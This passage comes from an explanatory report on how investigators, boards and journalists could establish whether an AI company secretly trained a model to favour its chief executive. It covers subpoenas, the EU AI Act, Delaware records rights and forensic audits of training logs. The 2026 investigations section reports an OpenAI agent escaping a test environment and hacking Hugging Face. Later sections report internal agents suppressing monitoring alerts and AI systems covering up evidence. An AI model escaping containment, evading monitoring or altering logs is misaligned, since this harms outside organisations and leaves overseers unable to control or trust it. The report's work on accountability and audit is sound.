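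The company's lawyers then negotiate with the agency's staff, whom FTC rules require them to meet within 14 days. The two sides usually argue about whose files the company will search, for which dates and with which search terms. An investigation of the invented case could easily fail at this stage. If the staff accept a search for only the word "loyalty", they will miss a project with a harmless code name, so the code name may be the most useful thing the employee can provide. The wording of the demand matters too, because a company asked for "models trained to favour the chief executive" can reply that it has none. A request for every training job that used more than 1,000 chips in a given month leaves less room for interpretation.

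A company that still objects can petition the commissioners to limit or quash (cancel) the demand, normally within 20 days of receiving it. The commissioners decide the petition themselves, and the FTC publishes both the petition and the ruling. This discourages some companies from filing, because publication reveals an investigation that might otherwise have stayed confidential.

The FTC can't punish a company for ignoring a demand. It has to ask a federal court to order compliance, and the company is in contempt only if it disobeys that order. Appeals can add months or years. But destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime even without a court order, with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

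Courts usually side with the agency because of *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The FTC had told salt producers to report how they were complying with an earlier order, and the producers objected that the agency was fishing for evidence. The Supreme Court held that a demand is lawful if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. Justice Robert Jackson compared an agency to a grand jury, which can investigate on mere suspicion or "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law.

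The test does not require proof of wrongdoing because the point of an investigation is to find out whether there was any. An agency that needed proof before it could demand information would face the circular problem that Kwon and Casper described. Under *Morton Salt*, an investigator can send a demand whether they give the employee's story a 31% chance of being true or a 4% chance.

The limits of the FTC's authority are a more serious obstacle. The agency polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Telling users that a chatbot is impartial when the company has secretly tuned it to favour the chief executive could well be deceptive. But a private model that only a few executives use has no customers, so the FTC would have to tie it to something the company told the public, such as a promise about safety controls. If the company has sold shares to the public, the Securities and Exchange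 Commission could instead use its subpoena power to investigate whether the company misled investors.

Courts can also narrow a demand that would seriously disrupt a business, or block one that an agency sent for an improper reason. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors the press, after finding that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. An AI company on bad terms with the administration might also argue that a demand is retaliation. *FTC demands Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny.

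### States, Congress and search warrants

State attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer-protection laws, and they can act when the federal government is unwilling to. Their main weakness is in enforcing orders against out-of-state companies. Alabama can order a San Francisco company to deliver documents to Montgomery, but if the company refused, Alabama might need a California court to enforce the order. Large companies generally negotiate rather than refuse, since they do business in every state.

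A congressional committee can issue a subpoena if it has a legislative purpose, meaning that the information could help Congress write or oversee laws. A committee considering AI legislation would have little trouble meeting that requirement, although it cannot investigate simply to expose or punish someone. Politics is a bigger limit because the majority party controls the committees, and many House chairs can issue subpoenas alone. An allegation that embarrasses the majority's allies may therefore never lead to a subpoena. Once it acts, Congress can go further than an agency because it does not consider itself bound by lawyer-client privilege and can publish what it finds.

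If a company refuses, the House or Senate can vote to refer it for criminal contempt, which leaves federal prosecutors to decide whether to bring charges, or can ask a court to order compliance. Both routes are slow. A Senate subcommittee subpoenaed the classified-advertising site Backpage in October 2015, the Senate voted to sue in March 2016, a judge ordered Backpage to comply in August, and the subcommittee published its findings in January 2017. The documents showed that Backpage had been deleting words that suggested child prostitution from advertisements before publishing them, which outsiders could not have established from the edited advertisements alone.

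A search warrant is faster and gives the company no time to delete or alter files, because agents arrive and copy them themselves. But a judge must first find probable cause that a search will turn up evidence of a particular crime, and must specify what the agents may look for. An insider's tip can be enough if investigators confirm some of it. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld a warrant based partly on an anonymous letter because police had confirmed most of its predictions about a couple's travel.

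The hypothetical case may not involve a crime. No general law forbids a company from training a model that favours its chief executive, so prosecutors would need an offence such as defrauding customers or investors, or using the model to break into computers.

| Tool | What officials need before using it | Warning to the company | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC civil investigative demand | Reason to believe the recipient has relevant information | Weeks, often more after negotiation | The FTC asks a federal court for an order |
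| State attorney general's subpoena | A possible breach of state law | Usually weeks | The state goes to court, perhaps in another state |
| Congressional subpoena | A legislative purpose and the support of the chair or committee | Weeks or months | A contempt vote, then prosecutors or a lawsuit |
| Search warrant | Probable cause and a judge's approval | None | Agents search anyway |

### The 2026 investigations

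On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI agent had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). According to OpenAI, the agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw (Boone, 2026).

Thirteen days later, the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They listed 11 kinds of material for OpenAI to keep, including records of the unreleased model involved, earlier intrusions, and complaints about safeguards. They also demanded that OpenAI protect staff who reported unlawful or harmful activity, and asked it to stop the kind of test that had led to the attack.

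This was a preservation demand, a notice requiring a company to keep records that may become evidence. It did not require OpenAI to hand anything over. Such a letter matters mainly in later litigation, because a company that has received one can hardly claim that it did not expect a lawsuit. The attorneys general warned that failing to keep the material could lead to court penalties.

Alabama followed on 20 August with a subpoena due 25 days later. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) contains 16 requests. Some concern the attack, such as those for the names of everyone involved and all documents about the testing. Others cover any other intrusion by an OpenAI model and "all materials" relating to the unreleased model. Read literally, "all materials" could include the weights. But the delivery instructions suggest that the state had office files in mind,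 since they call for page images on CD, DVD or an external hard drive, with spreadsheets and databases in their original form.

Alabama also asked OpenAI to identify every employee who had raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing. In the invented case, a similar request would lead an investigator to other witnesses and might hide the original source among them. It would also make the company list its internal critics, so the 15 states' warning against retaliation is worth repeating in any such subpoena.

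California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) then announced a subpoena about incidents involving OpenAI's models. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Bonta wanted more details about the models' security and risks. He sued OpenAI 47 days after serving the subpoena, accusing the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance.

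Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports California's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The two totals may be based on different definitions of an incident, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI provided the larger number voluntarily or because of the subpoena. A company spokesperson told Boone that OpenAI had been sharing information with Bonta's office, and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified.

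The FTC sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each ran to more than 50 pages and sought documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands but declined to say more about the investigation, which had begun in the summer. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi adds that people at other AI companies received such demands, but the FTC did not name them.

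The public does not know what OpenAI gave Alabama or what either company gave the FTC. That is normal during an investigation, but it means outsiders cannot yet judge how well the demands worked.

None of these investigations began with a secret insider allegation. The states' letter says that OpenAI recognised its own agent's role in the attack only after the victim, Hugging Face, had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. OpenAI then disclosed the incident itself. The letter also quotes a news report in which four people familiar with OpenAI's practices described staff struggling to keep up with test data, but these insiders were adding information about an event that everyone agreed had happened. If a model is secretly loyal to its company's chief executive, there may be no hacked company to report the misuse.

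Other investigations of OpenAI concerned its treatment of users. In June, New York served the company a subpoena on behalf of 42 attorneys general. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* says the subpoena covered advertising, health data and the handling of minors. The Miami Herald's *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* reports that it also sought information on deep learning models and internal policies. Florida is suing OpenAI and conducting a criminal investigation. In the civil complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI ignored repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company.

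### The European Union's powers

Unlike American consumer law, the EU's AI Act contains powers designed for AI models. Under Article 91, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the technical documentation that the Act already requires, and for anything else it needs to check compliance. The documentation must describe how the company trained the model, where the data came from, and how much computing and time the training took. Some of this information is directly relevant to the invented training run.

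Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself, either to judge compliance when the documents are not enough or to investigate systemic risks (large-scale dangers from the most capable models). A panel of independent scientists can prompt a systemic-risk investigation by issuing a formal alert. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation and can request access through a developer interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A company that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

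These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties on model providers. The Commission's digital omnibus amendments, proposed in November 2025, aimed to delay rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change this date. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

The Commission's powers would cover the public chatbot in the invented case if the company offers it in Europe, but they might not cover the private model. An explanatory passage in the Act exempts a model that a company uses purely internally, if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. The company would no doubt rely on this exemption. The Commission could reply that it needs the private model's records because the chatbot may be derived from that model, but no court has settled this argument. Neither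 article allows officials to search the company's offices without warning.

### What companies must report about internal use

Two American states require AI companies to disclose some information without being asked. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The office must receive reports of serious safety incidents within 15 days.

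SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or help with biological weapons. A model that secretly favours a chief executive would rarely qualify. The law also asks only for a summary of "any" assessment, so a company has nothing to summarise if the people running a secret model never assessed its risks. The reports are still useful to an investigator as a record of what the company told the state, because SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

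New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, including its provisions on internal use, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither law requires a company to list its internal models or the people who use them.

### Privilege, secrecy and silence

Even when a demand is valid, lawyer-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. The privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so emailing a training log to a lawyer does not make the log privileged. Companies often have a law firm commission their internal investigations in the hope of protecting the findings, with mixed success. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank would have needed a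 similar report for business reasons anyway.

Investigators can check a company's grounds for withholding documents by requiring it to itemize them. Alabama's subpoena required OpenAI to list the date, author, recipients and subject of every document it withheld, and the reason for withholding it. Even if a message stayed secret, its entry could show that the chief executive and three engineers wrote to a lawyer about a model during the alleged training run.

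Trade secrets are a weaker excuse, since they usually justify keeping documents confidential rather than withholding them from the government, and the FTC is not allowed to publish the ones it obtains. The dispute in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) is different because xAI was challenging a law that would make it reveal information about its training data to the public. Model weights are a harder case because a company could reasonably argue that copying its most valuable file onto a state agency's computers would make theft more likely. A judge might allow an inspection on the company's premises instead.

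National security restrictions can also keep evidence from investigators and courts. If the company does classified work for the armed forces, a state investigator without a security clearance cannot read the classified files, and the federal government can ask a court to keep state secrets out of a lawsuit. This could matter in a dispute about private use, because a classified project, like private use, would explain why only a few people had access to a model.

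A corporation can't refuse to produce its records on the ground that they would incriminate it. An executive called to testify can decline to answer for that reason, though a court in a civil case may sometimes hold that silence against the executive.

### Missing records and too many of them

Some records will no longer exist, because many systems delete chats and logs automatically, and the deletion can continue after a company should have stopped it. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats for a lawsuit over its app store. Google's chat system deleted many conversations after 24 hours by default. Alabama's instructions required OpenAI to say who destroyed each relevant document that no longer exists, and when, how and why.

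An AI company's own software may also have interfered with its records. Boone notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An executive who ordered the logging switched off could blame an agent, and investigators would need other evidence to disprove that claim.

A company may also be unaware of what it holds. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI did not discover or disclose two incidents it labelled "critical" until months after they happened. Alabama required a sworn statement that OpenAI's search was complete and that the company had withheld only privileged material. The person signing swears only to "the best of my knowledge and belief", so the statement could be truthful even if a small group had hidden a project from that person. Anyone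 who signed it knowing about the project could still face legal liability.

A demand can also return too many records to review. If a company's main internal platform produces 50 to 100 million AI transcripts a week, as the published figures for Anthropic imply, a demand covering six months would take in 1.3 to 2.6 billion of them, and the company could overwhelm investigators just by complying. Broad demands like Alabama's make sense when officials don't yet know what happened, but if an employee supplies a date and an account name, officials can request a set of transcripts small enough to read.

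Somebody also has to understand the records. A lawyer who specialises in misleading advertising may not notice that one saved copy of a model is missing from a sequence. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, November 2025) describes Bonta's plan to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Most states have a smaller technology industry to recruit from and a smaller budget, but they can share experts or hire consultants.

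### Demands to other companies

Investigators can bypass the accused company by sending demands to its cloud provider, data-centre landlord, chip supplier, data contractors and outside auditors. A promise of confidentiality to a customer doesn't excuse any of these firms from complying. Stanciuc reports that the FTC planned to send demands to third-party AI organisations. The Hugging Face investigations had many other possible sources. Duball reports that OpenAI had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations by 30 September, and some of them presumably have logs that OpenAI can't alter.

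Special rules apply to cloud providers under the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal privacy law that covers companies offering storage or computing to the public. An investigator with only a subpoena can get a customer's name, types and length of service, session times and payment details. More detailed customer records generally require a court order based on specific facts, and stored content generally requires a warrant, which a civil agency can't obtain. An investigator might therefore use a subpoena to confirm that the AI company rented chips in the month in question, but the provider could not hand over the training data in response.

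Investigators can avoid much of this by demanding the cloud files from the company itself. Alabama's subpoena covered everything under OpenAI's control, wherever it was stored. This approach again depends on the company's honesty, but investigators can compare what it produces with the provider's records. If those records show ten days of heavy use and the company produces no files from those days, investigators can ask it to explain why.

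A firm that writes training examples is not normally a cloud provider, so the 1986 law would not protect its files. If the company in the hypothetical case paid such a firm to write conversations that flattered the chief executive, the government could subpoena the order, the instructions to the writers and the conversations.

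## What can a board or a journalist establish without a subpoena?

A data contractor has to answer a subpoena, but it can ignore a journalist and probably a director of its client. Directors and journalists therefore depend mostly on what people are willing to give them, although directors have a legal right to see their own company's records.

### What directors can demand

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are all Delaware corporations. Section 220 of the state's General Corporation Law lets a director examine the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to a director's duties. Finding out whether the chief executive has secretly altered a model would qualify. The director does not need the rest of the board's support. If the company refuses, the director can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to order the inspection, and the company must then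 prove that the director's purpose is improper.

In practice, few directors could find a training job in the company's systems on their own. They would ask the general counsel, who would ask the head of computing, both of whom work for the chief executive. Either could leave something out of the file the director receives.

A board would usually respond to a serious allegation by forming a special committee, a small group of directors with no stake in the outcome. The committee hires an independent law firm to interview staff and collect documents. In the invented case, it would also need technical advisers who can read training logs.

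The accused executive can obstruct all of this. Forming the committee normally takes a majority of the board, which his allies may hold, and he can replace the directors if he controls most of the shareholders' votes. If the general counsel picks the law firm, the firm may rely on the company for work. Independent technical advisers are scarce because many people who understand frontier training work for the company or a rival. Advisers also need accounts and passwords from the staff they are investigating. An adviser should at least watch the administrator export the logs, since nobody can tell from a finished spreadsheet what was removed.

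The committee's own messages may not be private either. *Anonymous Sources*, a set of case summaries from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), includes a report that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal chats, email and documents. The team reportedly gave it news articles and used it to work out which employees had seen the leaked information. A company with such a tool could also use it to find a committee's source, so the committee should keep its correspondence off company systems.

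Employees also need a way to reach the committee. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* noted in 2025 that OpenAI's reporting channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against the complaint.

### What shareholders can demand

Section 220 gives shareholders a narrower right. Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery interprets Senate Bill 21's amended books and records* says that a shareholder must send a written demand under oath, in good faith and for a proper purpose. The demand must describe the purpose and the records with reasonable particularity. Investigating wrongdoing is a proper purpose if the shareholder can show a "credible basis" for suspecting it. Mondaq's *The Basics on Books and Records and SB 21* describes this as Delaware's lowest burden of proof and says that reputable news articles may be enough. Harvard Law School Forum on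 Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025) gives the example of an Amazon shareholder whose case the Delaware Supreme Court revived in July 2025 after a lower court dismissed it.

Articles with unnamed sources can count as evidence too. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Bright Line Rules in Section 220* (2026) reports that the court allowed this by three votes to two, in a case about the media company Paramount. Bloomberg Government's *Paramount Wins Round in Court Fight Over Skydance Deal Files* reports that the lower-court judge, Travis Laster, called such sources confidential rather than anonymous, because the people who brief reporters about mergers are usually the parties' own bankers, lawyers and publicists. That reasoning doesn't apply to a stranger's forum post, like the one about Llama 4.

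A successful demand may still produce very little. Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) describes how Delaware courts had gradually let shareholders see emails and text messages. In March 2025, the legislature restricted the right mainly to formal records such as board minutes and papers prepared for the board. If the chief executive hid the training run from the board, it won't appear in those records. The shareholder would learn that the directors had not discussed the run, which is to be expected whether it was secret or never happened.

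The process also relies on the company's honesty. In a case about a company that ignored a shareholder's lawsuit, a Delaware court pointed out that the company is likely to be the only party that knows which records are relevant.

The employee in the invented case may own shares and could in principle make a demand. But private companies often ask employees to waive this right when they receive shares, and a demand under oath would identify the employee as the source. The right also varies by state. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, is a Texas corporation, so its shareholders must rely on Texas law.

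### What OpenAI's directors knew

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Four of its six members made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three directors who did not work there, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The other two were Altman and the chair, Greg Brockman.

The directors got much of their information from the person they were investigating. McCauley testified in 2026 that Altman had resisted oversight and that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

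Some of the OpenAI directors' evidence did not depend on an insider's memo. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one. He also had not told the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Directors were surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it. The claim about the three enhancements was the easiest to test because it had a yes-or-no answer.

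Sutskever supplied much of the rest, as he described under sworn pretrial questioning in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, the independent directors asked him for supporting screenshots, and he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He wrote a second memo about Brockman.

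A lawyer for OpenAI then asked what he had checked. He had written that Altman lost an earlier job for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap about it. He also didn't speak to Jason Kwon, the executive at the centre of an alleged lie about a safety review, or to Diane Yoon, who had attended some of the meetings he described. When the lawyer asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to two other employees, but he didn't know whether they had.

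The memo was long but depended heavily on one person, Murati. She had also expressed doubts about Altman directly to other directors, which helped them judge her as a witness but did not give them a second witness.

Sutskever's answers are somewhat less reliable because he still had a large financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. But the admissions embarrassed him, and he did not withdraw his criticism of Altman. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and that second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation. His testimony is much better evidence about his own work than about what Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo did.

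The directors had a reason to be secretive. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". He sent it as a disappearing email so that it wouldn't leak. Secrecy protects an inquiry from the accused, but a committee also needs a permanent copy of its evidence. The directors could have kept a copy with outside lawyers and had them interview Kwon, Lightcap and Yoon on the same morning, before anyone could compare notes.

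### What the board said, and what the review found

OpenAI's board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. According to Fortune (2023), more than 500 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft in a letter that accused the directors of failing to provide evidence. Murati signed it. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she later testified that Altman had at times deceived her and others, but that she had wanted him to stay and had pressed the board for a fuller justification. Directors who rely on a witness should find out whether that person supports the action they plan to take.

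Governance experts told Fortune (2023) that excluding the chair, Brockman, was extraordinary. The exclusion is easier to understand now that the second memo is public knowledge, since he was a subject of the complaints.

Altman returned within days. On 8 December a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion but had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. It concluded that the board had removed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, finances or statements to investors, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

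WilmerHale also found that the November announcement accurately recounted the board's decision and reasons. This means the directors were honest about why they acted, but it doesn't establish that Altman had misled them. The summary doesn't describe the alleged incidents or identify which of them happened. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) also describes a published summary, so outsiders had the conclusions without the evidence.

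The committee was in an awkward position because its members, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back. They were also reviewing a dispute whose outcome the company had already reversed. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence. Publishing the findings on each incident, with names removed if necessary, would have let others judge for themselves.

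Sworn testimony later added detail about one incident. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, and that she did not believe him. Murati heard Altman's claim firsthand, but Kwon, one of the lawyers, would be a better witness to what they had decided. AIWI's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation says the lawyer denied giving the approval. Sutskever, who had included the episode in his memo, admitted in his deposition that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review.

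*Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Altman testified there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board". He also said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations, which is plausible because the directors never put them to him before they acted. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But the case concerned OpenAI's charitable purpose and did not settle whether Altman had been candid in 2023.

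The directors had good grounds to investigate and could have documented some specific discrepancies, but they did not turn these into findings their own staff would accept.

### How a journalist can check the story

The accused executive does not control a journalist's salary, computer or colleagues, but everything starts with what the source can provide.

A journalist should first preserve the document by keeping an untouched copy of each file and recording its hash, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if anyone alters them. Besides the checks on signatures and other participants' copies described earlier, the journalist can check small details against outside information, such as whether the people in the chat held those job titles on that date or whether the computing cluster had opened yet. The journalist can also ask another employee who has seen the document to describe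 it before being shown the copy.

Transformer's reporter, who has worked extensively with whistleblowers, says almost all of them try official channels before going to the media. A journalist should therefore ask for the earlier complaint. An email sent to a manager in March, before the employee fell out with the company, is better evidence than an account written in November.

The next step is to find people who learned the facts separately. In the 16 AI safety cases that AIWI summarises, the number of insiders ranged from one to more than 30. An outside organisation can be more useful than another insider. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the process, reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. AIWI says that METR, an independent group that evaluated OpenAI's models, corroborated the report. AIWI relied on public information, and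 its *Case Studies* says that it did not ask the companies to corroborate that information. A journalist should therefore return to the original reporting before using any of these cases.

Public records can support or contradict a source's account. Professional profiles show who worked where, securities filings describe a company's equipment, and court files sometimes contain internal documents that journalists could not otherwise have obtained. Sutskever's deposition is an example, though it became public almost two years after the events.

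The journalist has to ask the company for its side with precise questions, such as "Did staff run a fine-tuning job on 2,000 chips in March, and who approved it?", and can't treat a refusal to comment as proof either way. The company may use the questions to find the source or delete records, so the journalist should finish collecting evidence before asking and paraphrase documents instead of quoting distinctive phrases.

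### Reuters and Meta's chatbot rules

A Reuters investigation of Meta shows most of these steps. In August 2025 the reporter Jeff Horwitz described "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages that permitted Meta's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to generate false medical information. AIWI says the insider was an anonymous Meta employee.

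Reuters authenticated a single document without several witnesses by asking Meta about it. According to the version of the story in Global News, Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages about flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. Companies have good reason to deny a damaging forgery, so a confirmation like this is strong evidence.

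Horwitz also worded the story carefully. The document could prove what the rules permitted but not how often chatbots had behaved that way, and he wrote only about what was permitted. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules "according to the document", so readers could see where that claim came from.

AIWI lists what followed: a letter from 44 state attorneys general to AI companies, a Senate investigation, an FTC inquiry and a new Meta policy for teenagers. It doesn't report any findings from the inquiries about how the chatbots had actually behaved. The *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots* from Senator Markey's office cites the Reuters article, so it isn't a second source for the same facts. The best confirmation still comes from Meta, which confirmed that the rules existed and that it removed them.

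### One week on the invented case

The table assumes that the employee approaches an independent director and a journalist on the same Monday, that the board forms a committee at once, and that its technical adviser gets access to the company's systems.

| Part of the allegation | What the committee could establish | What the journalist could establish |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 chips ran for ten days | Probably whether the job ran and who requested it | Perhaps the same, with authentic messages and a second witness |
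| The run was meant to favour the chief executive | Only with a written order, the training data or a witness who prepared it | The same, but with less chance of finding any of them |
| A few people use the model through an unlogged account | Whether the account exists and who has permission to use it, but probably not what they did | Very little, unless one of the users talks |
| A version runs in the public chatbot | Which model the chatbot uses and, if release records are intact, what the company built it from | Whether the answers visibly favour him, but not why |

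The committee could establish almost nothing if the chief executive has a friendly majority on the board. A single director would then have to go to court for the records, and would be unlikely to get an order by Friday. A shareholder would have to wait even longer, because the law gives the company five business days to answer a demand before the shareholder can sue.

If the committee gets access, its lawyers should tell staff to keep all relevant records. They should then hold separate interviews, all on the same day, with the people who manage the chips, the fine-tuning team and the employees with access to the account. The directors should also put the specific claims to the chief executive before they announce any conclusion.

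The journalist may have nothing fit to publish after a week. If they have genuine messages about the chips, a second witness and a reply from the company, a fair report might read: "An employee alleges that the company trained a model to favour its chief executive. Messages seen by this newspaper show staff reserving 2,000 chips for ten days in March, but do not show what the job was for. The company says it was routine." The messages alone would fall far short of supporting a headline about a secretly loyal model.

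## What would a forensic audit of company records look for?

A board committee or regulator with access to the company's systems still has to know which records to ask for. Companies keep these records to run their business rather than to detect misconduct by executives, so each one shows only part of what happened.

| Record | What it shows | Part of the invented case it tests | How it can mislead |
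|---|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduler logs | Who started each job, on which chips, and for how long | Whether the ten-day run happened | A job can have a false or meaningless name |
| Experiment tracker | The settings, data and results of each training run | What the run was meant to change | Engineers can leave a run out |
| Saved model versions | The weights at several points in a run | Whether training altered the model | The file does not show who wanted the change |
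| Training-data manifests | Which version of which dataset went into a run | Whether the run was meant to favour the chief executive | A manifest lists the files, so the auditor also needs the files |
| Code and system prompt histories | Who changed each line, when, and who approved it | Whether the chatbot has hidden instructions | An administrator may be able to rewrite the history |
| Serving settings | Which model and prompt answer which users | Whether a version runs in the public chatbot | The settings may differ for a few accounts |
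| Access logs | Who created an account or opened the weights | Who can use the private model | Several people may share a login |
| Internal usage logs | What people asked the model and what it answered | What the private users did | The account may be unlogged |
| Bills and meter readings | Chip-hours and electricity used | Whether a job is missing from the logs | They cannot show what a job was for |

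The experiment tracker is especially valuable because repeating the run would not recreate its contents. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) calls such a record the only authoritative account of how a model came to be.

An auditor who examines only the company's main saved models could miss the alteration. As Cesarano and Monperrus explain, LoRA fine-tuning leaves the original weights untouched and stores the change in a small separate file called an adapter. Routing rules in the serving settings can also send some users to a different model. To test the claim about the public chatbot, the auditor needs the adapters and the routing rules as well as the model.

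### The audit, step by step

The auditor should first preserve the records by turning off automatic deletion, suspending the accused executive's power to delete files, and copying the logs that expire soonest. *Model Standard Operation Procedures for Computer Forensics*, from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), advises examiners to work on copies instead of the originals where possible.

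The auditor then hashes each copy and starts a chain-of-custody record, which lists who held the copy, when, and what they did with it. Without that record, the company could later claim that the auditor had altered a damaging log. If a saved model is too large or too sensitive to take away (a trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes), the auditor can hash the file where it is and have it locked.

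A hash made in November cannot reveal a change made in October, so the auditor must also find out who could have altered each record. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades evidence by the strongest adversary it would survive. An AI agent's own account of its actions gets the lowest grade. Logs that the agent can't change but the company can are one grade higher, and ordinary internal logs usually rank no higher than that. The higher grades require safeguards that the company set up before the dispute.

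The chief executive in the invented case may not have an administrator's password, but he could have ordered someone who does to alter the logs. AI agents could also have altered them. METR, the independent evaluation group, argued in October 2026 that companies should protect their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

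The auditors would next build a timeline, with every record converted to the same time zone. If the employee is right, a message ordering the work should come first, followed by a new dataset, the chip reservation, a series of saved models and a new account. The order can disprove parts of the story. For example, if the public chatbot's model last changed three days before the run began, the chatbot cannot be using the run's output.

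The auditor should then compare records that different people control. Auditors of listed US companies follow *AS 1105*, a Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard that treats evidence from a knowledgeable outside source as more reliable than evidence that comes only from inside the company. It also requires them to consider whether the company has modified an outside document before handing it over. The auditor should therefore get the cloud provider's invoice directly from the provider.

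Interviews are more useful once the auditor has the timeline. The auditor can ask each engineer what the 2,000 chips were used for that month before showing anyone the log, and can ask whether the company has machines not listed in its inventory. The PCAOB does not accept staff interviews alone as sufficient evidence, so the auditor must check the answers against the records.

The last step is to look for gaps. Many schedulers number jobs in sequence, so a deleted job may leave a missing number. An action that nobody logged is harder to find because, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out, it leaves no gap in the chain of entries. An intact log may therefore be incomplete, so the auditor needs some other measure of what the machines did.

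### Finding a missing ten-day job

Compute accounting checks whether a company's declared workloads add up to the total capacity of its chips. Suppose the company rents 20,000 chips for a 30-day month, which gives it 14.4 million chip-hours. If someone deleted the scheduler log's entry for the job the employee alleges, the cloud provider would still have its own record of when each chip was busy.

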